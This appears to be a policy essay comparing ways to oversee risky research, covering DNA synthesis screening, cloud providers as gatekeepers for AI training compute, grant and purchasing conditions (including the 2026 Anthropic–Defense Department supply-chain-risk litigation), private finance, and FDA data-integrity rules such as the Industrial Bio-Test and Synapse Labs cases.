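*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, collects American experts' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it covers only new synthesisers and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in use. She added that scientists can alter a pathogen's DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would have enough money for all the work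 it must do quickly.

A company that pays for its own research, as Tonix did with horsepox, can still buy from any supplier. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the federal government funds about 75% of American life sciences research, so the policy covers most of the field. But it leaves out the private firms that are hardest to regulate by other means. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient. NTI notes that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

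### Bills that would cover every supplier

Two bills in Congress would remove the dependence on grants. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers. It would also require safeguards against buyers who split an order among several suppliers, according to Rocco's *ARI endorses bipartisan legislation to screen gene synthesis orders*. The House bill is H.R. 10197.

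Senator Cotton's office announced that three DNA makers, Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, had endorsed the Senate bill. They already screen, so a universal rule would mostly add to their competitors' costs. Mehta and Hopkins support legislation but warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones and could end up protected from competition. At least two non-profit projects now offer free screening software, which reduces that risk.

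Neither bill has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a combined bill early in the next one. The European Union is considering a law that would require screening by every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance. China has no national policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC.

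A rule for the whole American market would also affect suppliers abroad. American buyers make roughly 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that such a rule could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to Americans. Reaching that share depends on those suppliers applying the same checks to their other customers.

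### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Heim and colleagues proposed a similar role for the companies that rent out AI chips. These companies would protect their customers' models from theft, record who uses large amounts of compute, check what developers tell the government, and limit or cut off service to customers that break the rules.

Verification would involve confirming the customer's identity, working out whether a job was training a model or running a finished one, and adding up the compute. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its cloud company has records of renting it 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. That is enough for about 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times the declared amount, so officials would have good reason to ask how the rest of the compute was used.

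Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies can do most of this without reading a customer's code or data. For billing, they already track how many chips each customer rents and for how long. They can also measure how heavily the machines are used and how much data passes between them.

A cloud company still knows much less about an order than a DNA supplier does. A DNA supplier can use software to compare a sequence with known pathogens, but a cloud company can't tell from a request for 32,000 chips what model the customer plans to build. It can see that the order is large and find out who placed it, but judging whether the model would be dangerous requires test results that only the developer has, or an evaluation of the finished model.

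### The rules for foreign customers

The American government has focused on foreigners who rent American computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses, sources of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have restricted or prohibited accounts linked to particular people or countries.

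The identity checks rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. The duty to report AI training came from Biden's 2023 order and lost its legal basis when Trump revoked that order. The 2021 order stayed in place, but no final rule appears to have followed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese developer can therefore generally rent chips that export controls prevent it from buying. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres with Nvidia chips.

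Under a narrower restriction, described in LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, American people and companies need a licence before they "support" work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the military intelligence operations of certain countries. "Support" includes any service they know may assist such work. In May 2025 BIS told cloud companies that this restriction could apply to renting out chips for AI training. Because it depends on what the provider knows about the customer's purpose, a provider that asks few questions is less likely to need a licence.

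The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power over rented chips. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, would let officials require a licence for remote access if the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Officials would still have to write the detailed rules.

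The Senate has been slower. A Republican and a Democrat announced a companion bill in December 2025 (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The think tank IAPS supports the idea but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The legislation was still moving through Congress at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It is not one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill, so it will probably have to start again in the new Congress.

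None of these measures would make a cloud company check what an American developer was training.

### Developers that own their data centres

Cloud companies can't act as gatekeepers for a developer that has its own chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips that it designs and runs in its own data centres. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2. Meta has built most of its own computing capacity, although it also signed large rental contracts in 2025. These companies are like a laboratory that has a benchtop synthesiser and so has no outside supplier to refuse its orders. The American DNA policy deals with this by requiring the check to be inside the synthesiser. The equivalent for AI would be to build verification into the chips, but the technology for that is not ready.

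OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on other companies' data centres. OpenAI used Microsoft's at first, and by the end of 2025 it also had agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. The Amazon contract was worth $38 billion over seven years. Anthropic has trained its models mostly on chips from Amazon and Google, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Both developers had also announced plans for data centres built for their own use, so cloud companies may have less control over the two developers in future.

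Several of these suppliers have invested in their customers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google was also a shareholder. A cloud company that cut off such a customer would lose revenue and reduce the value of its own investment. Kraakman's conditions require a gatekeeper that can and will prevent misconduct, and a supplier in this position has strong reasons to give its customer the benefit of the doubt.

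Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, so they compete with cloud customers who do the same. A supplier that had to examine a rival's training runs could learn when the rival's next model was due and roughly how large it would be. It might also be too quick to suspend the rival's service on safety grounds. A law could reduce both problems by stating exactly which facts the supplier must report, requiring it to send the reports to a government agency instead of its own AI staff, and leaving suspension decisions to officials. The supplier's role would then resemble that of a bank reporting large cash deposits.

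### What a provider can see

Confidential computing can hide a customer's code, data and model from the cloud company, but the company still knows how many chips it bills for. It can therefore calculate an upper limit on any customer's computation without seeing the work. For example, 32,000 H100s could perform at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. It is harder for the company to tell how much of that capacity went into training, because a customer can make training look like other work.

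A customer can also split a job among several providers. Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days with each of three cloud companies, copying the partly trained model from one to the next. If the run uses 10²⁶ FLOP in total, each company sees only a third of it, well below the Californian threshold. The developer does not need fast connections between distant data centres, because it uses only one at a time.

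DNA suppliers face the same difficulty with split orders. Epstein and colleagues recount that in 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders placed with different suppliers. A government could do the same for compute by having every cloud company report its largest customers to one agency, which would add up each customer's use. The agency would also have to know who controlled each customer, because otherwise a developer could place each order through a different shell company. Cloud companies outside the country would not report unless their own governments required it.

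### Objections on privacy and cost

A DNA order can reveal a company's unfinished product, so customers worry about who will see it. Early screening software compared sequences on the supplier's computers instead of sending them to an outside database. SecureDNA, a free system that began at MIT, encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. This keeps the customer's design private and prevents anyone from using the system to obtain the list.

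Cloud companies have promised business customers that they will not look at their data, and foreign customers may suspect that any report to the U.S. government is spying. A report limited to the customer's identity and total compute would keep that data private, but a competitor could still use it to estimate a developer's budget and release schedule, so the agency holding the reports would have to guard them as carefully as tax records.

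Companies that commented on an early outline of the identification rule in 2021 also warned about cost and the loss of business to foreign rivals. The objection about cost is reasonable for the version proposed in 2024, which was not limited to large AI customers. A company would have had to check every customer, including people renting a single small server, to find out which ones were foreign.

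A rule limited to large rentals of AI chips would be much cheaper. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 32,000 chips for 90 days costs about $138 million, so even a $10,000 investigation of the customer would add less than 0.01% to the bill. DNA suppliers can't spread the cost this way because they fill many cheap orders. Losing business abroad is a harder problem to solve. A foreign competitor with enough advanced chips could attract customers by not checking them, though export controls limit how many chips some competitors can get.

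### The five tests applied to suppliers

| Test | DNA suppliers | Cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Strong for laboratories that cannot make their own DNA; there are other ways to get or alter a pathogen | Strong for developers that rent; none for those that own enough chips |
| Visibility | Good, because the order describes the product | Good for the number of chips, poor for what they compute |
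| Denial | A supplier can refuse an order, but the buyer can try another | A provider can stop a run that is under way, though it may have invested in the customer |
| Timing | Before the laboratory receives the DNA | Before or during training |
| Reach | Federal grantees from October 2027; private buyers only if Congress acts | No general duty to check customers in the United States; the pending bill concerns access from abroad |

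A cloud company keeps its chips, so it can cut off a customer's access partway through a training run, whereas a DNA supplier loses control of the material once it ships the package. At present, the cloud company would decide for itself whether to cut off access, under its own contract. American officials can enforce DNA screening only through the buyer's grant.

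## Conditions attached to money

The DNA screening policy of November 2026 relies on government control of research funding, a power governments have used for decades. A government can refuse to pay for an experiment that no law forbids, and it can require the scientists it funds to follow rules on safety, ethics and record-keeping.

In the United States, a federal research grant normally goes to the university rather than the scientist. The notice of award sets out the conditions, often by reference to much longer policies, and the university accepts them for all its staff when it draws the money. If someone breaks the conditions, the agency can withhold payments, refuse to cover costs, end the grant or bar the university from future awards.

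The penalty can extend well beyond the project at fault. In June 2001 a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died after taking part in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The next month federal officials suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people. They began lifting the suspension within days, but every other university could see that one bad study might halt its other research too.

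Grant conditions can also apply to work a scientist does abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into bone marrow cells from two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He faced no criminal charge but lost some of his federal grants, though only after he had treated the patients.

Agencies seldom observe the research directly, so they depend on insiders to report violations. A university that falsely certifies its compliance may be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss. An employee who brings a successful case can keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, so the people best placed to notice a violation have a financial reason to report it.

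### Private work that grant rules reach

If an institution receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research, all its recombinant DNA work must follow the NIH guidelines, including projects that companies fund. A company that runs its own laboratory and receives no NIH money does not have to follow them unless a local law, such as the Cambridge ordinance, requires it.

Many firms followed the NIH guidelines anyway. Around 1980, Genentech and Eli Lilly asked the NIH to approve large batches of engineered bacteria, although neither had to. Firms hoped that complying would discourage Congress from passing a stricter law. They also knew that if someone sued over an accident, a jury might treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care.

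Universities often find it simpler to apply one standard to all research than to check who paid for each experiment. They could once tick a box on a federal form to promise that all their studies on people would follow the federal rules. Many ticked it, but others left it blank because the promise exposed them to federal penalties over work the government had not funded. Officials dropped the option after they rewrote the rules in 2017, though a university may still apply the same standard to all its studies voluntarily.

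The Constitution limits the conditions the government can attach to funding. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its own programme paid for, but it could not use the grant to control what the groups said outside that programme. A rule about laboratory safety is easier to defend, because it concerns conduct, than a rule about what a grantee may publish from privately funded work.

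### The pause on virus experiments

In October 2014, after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying them.

Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had made exceptions for ten of them. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal before funding. Neither the pause nor the review applied to companies spending their own money.

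Even inside a university, it can be hard to say whose money paid for an experiment. In 2022 scientists at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. NIH officials said they should have heard about the plan in advance. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and that federal grants had supported only some of the tools. It also said that Boston's public health commission had approved the work, so the city had a clearer claim to oversee it than NIH did.

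President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research went further than the 2014 pause. It halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy, and gave them 120 days to write it. It also told agencies to make compliance a condition of every life sciences grant, worded to bring violations under the False Claims Act. Grantees had to certify that they did not take part in or fund dangerous research abroad that broke the rules, so the condition also covered money that did not come from the government.

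The order also addressed research that received no federal money. Grant conditions could not control this research, so the order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" it across the country, and told them to propose legislation if they lacked the authority.

In July 2025 the NIH told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The 120 days allowed for a new policy ran out in September without one. The DNA screening rules of November 2026 also did not cover private buyers. Eighteen months after the order, the government had increased its control mainly over scientists it already funded.

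### Embryo research in two countries

Embryo research gives the clearest comparison between controlling research funding and controlling the research itself, because the United States and Britain took opposite approaches to it.

Congress has never banned research on human embryos. Since 1996 it has attached the Dickey–Wicker amendment to the annual health budget, which bars spending that money on creating embryos for research or on research that destroys them. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells with money from a company, Geron. He worked in a separate laboratory to avoid using federally funded equipment.

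In 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to stem cell lines that already existed. Some universities responded by buying second sets of microscopes and freezers and labelling them by source of funds. In 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research. The state set its own conditions, including a limit of 8 to 12 days on the age of the embryos from which scientists could take cells. But those conditions bound only recipients of the state's money. In 2017 a team in Oregon used institutional and private funds to edit a disease-causing mutation in human embryos.

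The federal government had also given up the chance to attach conditions when it refused to pay. The same had happened with in vitro fertilisation. Federal agencies declined to fund research on it in the 1970s and 1980s, and it developed in private clinics with much less federal oversight than most of medicine.

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. A regulator licenses each research project for up to three years, inspects the laboratory and must be satisfied that the project needs embryos. Nobody may keep an embryo for more than 14 days. Unlicensed research is punishable by up to two years in prison, and keeping an embryo past the limit by up to ten. These rules apply regardless of who funds the research. In 2016 the regulator licensed Kathy Niakan, at the Francis Crick Institute in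 London, to edit genes in embryos, a year before the Oregon team published its work.

The British law still depended on a definition, as the select agent list does. The 1990 Act described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, and in November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act therefore did not cover embryos made by cloning. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling.

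The comparison is an imperfect test of enforcement. Congress acted mainly because many voters did not want their taxes spent on destroying embryos, and the amendment stopped that spending. Several American states also have their own bans. But the funding rule did less to control what scientists do, because it moved the work to other funders, while the licence applied no matter who paid.

### Public money and AI developers

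Federal agencies outside defence spend roughly $3 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), citing a securities filing. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 300 times the annual federal spending. The comparison is rough because the commitments stretch over years and much of the computing will serve customers, but no plausible correction would make a frontier developer depend on research grants.

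A rule modelled on the NIH guidelines could require any recipient of a federal AI grant to follow federal safety standards in all of its AI training. A university would probably accept that condition, but a frontier developer could give up the grant to avoid it.

Larger benefits can carry stronger conditions. The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises American chip factories, and companies that take the money must agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. The government can reclaim the whole subsidy from a company that breaks the agreement. Several of the world's largest chipmakers accepted these terms because the awards were worth billions of dollars.

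Governments can also attach conditions to the use of public land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centres, and developers would have had to evaluate the national security implications of the models they built there. That would have been a condition on training itself, though developers could have avoided it by building on private land. President Trump revoked the order that July.

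### The government as a customer

Frontier developers sell to the government, which can set terms as a customer. Recent American rules on buying AI have mostly concerned the product and the data. Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without an agency's consent. A July 2025 order against "woke AI" requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A supplier whose contract ends because it broke those terms must pay the cost of removing its model. Neither rule covers how dangerous a model might be or how the developer handled it during training.

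The most serious test of purchasing power came in 2026, when the Defense Department used it to try to make Anthropic drop restrictions the company considered necessary for safety.

U.S. defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ban was purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

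In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

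### Each side's case

The department argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After it became clear that the company could not access the model once the department had installed it, the government made the narrower argument that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update.

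Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions without human control, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The company repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, its lawyer said the government could just not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). He objected to the supply-risk label, which officials typically reserve for companies from adversary countries.

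The company sued in two courts because the department had made two designations under different statutes (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026), and the courts disagreed.

| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
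| Risk of sabotage | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | A reasonable fear |
| Statute | The designation exceeded it | The designation complied with it; the dissenting judge disagreed |

Judge Rita Lin in California relied partly on what officials did at the time. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. The day after the department finalised the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

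The appeals court majority drew the opposite conclusion from the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department kept doing business with it until negotiations failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority also accepted that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. The timing fits the majority's account of why the department stopped buying, but it explains less well why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, which was at issue in California.

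For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the decision would expose American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

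### How much pressure a customer can apply

The direct purchase was small, since Anthropic earns $200 million in about 26 hours at its third-quarter rate. The wider ban was a much bigger threat. Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of the ban, and a business partner switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration before the California court suspended the ban in March. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

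Anthropic still did not give in, but the court's order spared it most of the damage, so nobody knows what the full ban would have achieved. Other developers may have been easier to persuade. OpenAI signed its own classified contract with the department the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had taken note of that action. It sees the same pressure in the later export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

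A future administration could use purchasing to demand more safety instead of less, for example by buying only from developers that let inspectors examine their training runs. Neither court questioned the government's freedom to choose its suppliers. The lawsuits concern what else the government may do to a company that refuses its terms. But a purchasing rule would bind only developers that want to sell to the government, and it would last only as long as the officials who wrote it chose to keep it.

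### Investors, lenders and insurers

Private finance looks like a better source of pressure, since frontier developers have needed enormous amounts of it. Investors can demand information and board seats, and they can make each payment depend on a promise. But the terms that have become public mostly protect the investor's money.

One contract does limit training. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft could pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI existed, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies described as much larger than the biggest training runs of the time. Although the clause divides up a market and has no stated safety purpose, it shows that companies can limit training compute by contract.

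The clearest safety terms came from state officials who had leverage over an investment. OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of its promised funding conditional on the restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the change. They agreed not to in return for commitments that a safety committee would oversee model development and could halt a release. The committee's independence is limited because it belongs to OpenAI's non-profit parent. The attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI had begun as a charity and wanted to change its structure.

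Anthropic's investors have accepted less control than usual. Google held about 14% of the company in early 2025, with no voting rights or board seat. Selling shares to the public does force a company to disclose more, and the $895 billion figure became public through a securities filing.

Some lenders have a more concrete power because they hold AI chips as security. CoreWeave, a cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023. A lender could in principle seize chips from a borrower that broke a safety clause. But lenders write these contracts to make sure they are repaid, and no published loan agreement appears to make safe training a condition.

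Many insurers have so far preferred to avoid AI risk, though they once seemed likely to act as private regulators by charging careless developers more. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had sought permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. A few specialist insurers do offer cover and audit the customer's AI system first, but they examine how the finished system behaves in use, not how it was trained.

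Insurers might have more influence over AI training if insurance were mandatory, as it is for nuclear power. American law requires reactor owners to carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and the insurers send their own engineers to inspect. No law requires an AI developer to insure a training run, so an insurer that set strict terms would probably lose the customer.

### The five tests applied to money

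| Test | Research grants | Government purchases | Private finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Strong for universities, weak for frontier developers | Weak for the largest developers, unless contractors must also stay away | Strong while a developer depends on outside capital |
| Visibility | Depends on the grantee's reports and on whistleblowers | The buyer can test the product but sees little of the training | Investors can demand records, but few public terms concern training |
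| Denial | Officials can stop payments and bar future grants | Officials can stop buying; the courts disagree about wider penalties | A funder can refuse more money, but another may provide it |
| Timing | Before the work, though penalties come afterwards | Usually after training | Before training, if the contract says so |
| Reach | Recipients, and sometimes all their research | Firms that want government business | Firms that take the money, at home or abroad |

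Drug companies also pay for much of their own research, and most could manage without a federal grant. They still follow detailed federal rules on that research because they need a regulator to accept the results.

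## Regulators who refuse the results of improper research

A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to submit evidence that the medicine is safe and works, and the FDA can disregard evidence from research that broke its rules. The company therefore has a reason to follow those rules years before it applies for approval, and to check that the laboratories it hires do too.

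Congress created this power after two disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then made companies submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to object, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes similar approval for AI models. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, a 1962 law also required evidence of effectiveness and extended the period to 180 days.

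### Permission, inspection and refusal

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug for sale after the research is done, but it can also block a trial before it starts. Federal law bans shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, so a company that wants to test one in people must first file an investigational new drug application. The application describes the animal studies, the manufacturing process and the plan for the trial. The trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days and an ethics committee approves the plan. These requirements apply whoever pays for the trial.

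The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which stops researchers from giving people a drug, if a trial looks too dangerous or the agency has too little information to judge. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The following January the agency halted all human trials at the university's gene therapy institute after FDA inspectors found that the researchers had failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The FDA had permitted the trial, but it relied on the researchers to report problems.

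Animal safety studies must follow rules called good laboratory practice (GLP), and human trials must follow rules called good clinical practice. Inspectors compare the raw records with what the company submitted. They may find nothing wrong, ask for voluntary corrections or recommend official action. The FDA can then reject a study, which may leave the company without enough evidence for approval.

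The FDA can also disqualify people and laboratories. An investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules may lose the right to receive experimental drugs, and officials re-examine the applications that relied on their work. The agency can disqualify an animal-testing laboratory if lesser measures, such as rejecting individual studies, would not be enough.

A company does not always need the FDA's permission to begin a trial in another country. But if it wants to use the results in an American application, the trial must have followed good clinical practice, and inspectors must be able to check the data on site. American officials have no power to search a laboratory in Mumbai, but they can refuse its results if it turns inspectors away.

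Refusing results also takes less proof than punishing fraud. A prosecutor must prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but a regulator can refuse approval if the company fails to show that its evidence is reliable.

### Industrial Bio-Test

Refusing the results of improper research doesn't work if the regulator believes invented data. In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, carried out an estimated 35% to 40% of the toxicology tests in the United States. Chemical and drug companies used its studies to get approval for insecticides, medicines, soaps and food additives.

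*Faking it* (1983), from an environmental group's publication, The Amicus Journal, describes the laboratory using grand jury testimony. A faulty watering system flooded one animal room, which the staff called "the Swamp". Mice drowned in their feeding troughs, and some rats rotted before anyone could examine them. Technicians testified that managers told them to replace dead animals without recording it.

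The drug company Syntex nearly caught IBT's fraud. It had paid IBT for a two-year rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug. IBT killed the rats after 22 months and, according to the testimony, filled in results for blood and urine tests that nobody had done. In November 1971 a Syntex toxicologist complained that regulators in four countries would reject the report and asked for a corrected version. IBT sent a revised report, Syntex submitted it, and the FDA accepted it. Because Syntex feared a refusal, it checked whether the report would satisfy regulators, but it did not check whether the data were real.

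A regulator's request for raw data also failed to expose IBT. Canadian officials were suspicious of a mouse study of two pesticides and asked for a full record of the deaths. An IBT technician spent months constructing a consistent set of numbers, which the Canadians and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepted.

In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, picked the naproxen study for a spot check. The report said that none of the rats had developed cancer, which is implausible because some old rats always develop it. When he visited IBT to see the records, he found that some rats were recorded as dead in one part of the study and alive in another.

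Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an opinion article hostile to the EPA, reports that the agency privately estimated that about 80% of the data IBT had provided for chemical registrations was nonexistent, fraudulent or invalid. The estimate is consistent with the audits, in which American and Canadian scientists rejected the vast majority of nearly 2,000 key studies, according to The Amicus Journal. In October 1983 a federal judge in Chicago convicted three former IBT managers of mail fraud and lying to the government. One of them, Paul Wright, had worked for Monsanto, a major IBT customer, before and after his time at IBT.

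Refusing the data was harder once the products were on sale. The EPA decided in 1980 that companies must replace invalid studies, and that it would consider cancelling a product's registration if all the data behind it were invalid, according to what appears to be the EPA's review of the affair. Retesting took years, and the public meanwhile used the products without knowing whether they would pass. In April 1982, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1982), a trade union federation and an environmental group complained that about 200 pesticides registered on the basis of IBT studies were still in use. Some pesticides, including the two in the Canadian case, passed when companies repeated the tests.

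### Good laboratory practice

The FDA proposed its GLP rules in 1976, after inspections at IBT and the drug company G.D. Searle, and the rules took effect in June 1979 (*35 Years of GLP in Germany*). The EPA issued similar standards in November 1983 and named IBT as the reason (EPA, 1983).

A laboratory must write a study plan before it starts, put one scientist in charge, identify each animal, calibrate its equipment and keep the raw data. A quality assurance unit, independent of the people running the study, must check their work. Someone could still invent a result, but they would have to forge many matching records and get them past the quality assurance unit.

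A company that submits a study to the EPA must state that the study followed GLP, describe where it did not, or admit that the company does not know. The EPA may refuse to treat non-compliant data as reliable. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Pesticide Safety* (2014), the EPA extended its GLP standards in 1989 to nearly all the research behind pesticide applications.

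Critics say regulators now give GLP too much weight. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* objects to how American and European agencies assessed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. The agencies gave special prominence to two industry-funded GLP studies, and much less weight to many government-funded studies by leading academic scientists that had not followed GLP. *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* defends the agencies on the grounds that GLP studies use validated methods and keep raw data that officials can audit.

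GLP makes it easier to find out what a laboratory did, but it cannot guarantee that the laboratory chose an experiment sensitive enough to detect the harm. A regulator can require GLP from companies, which profit from a favourable result, and still consider independent studies on their merits.

### Synapse Labs

Drug companies now contract out much of their testing, often abroad. In December 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced the outcome of its review of Synapse Labs, a contractor in Pune, India. Synapse ran bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic medicine releases the same amount of drug into the body as the original. According to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023), inspectors had found irregularities in Synapse's data and computer systems.

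Synapse had tested more than 400 medicines for companies in the European Union. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) found enough other evidence for about 35 of them, and for one more on re-examination. It recommended suspending the rest or refusing to authorise them, and the European Commission made this binding on 24 May 2024, according to EMA's *Synapse* (2024). The FDA rejected Synapse's studies the following month.

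Under Europe's decision, companies that had hired Synapse had to supply new evidence to get their products back on the market, whether or not they had known of the problems. The FDA also holds companies responsible, and its *Notifications on Data Integrity* says they must ensure the integrity of their own study data. A company that can lose a product through a contractor's misconduct has good reason to send its own auditors to check the contractor.

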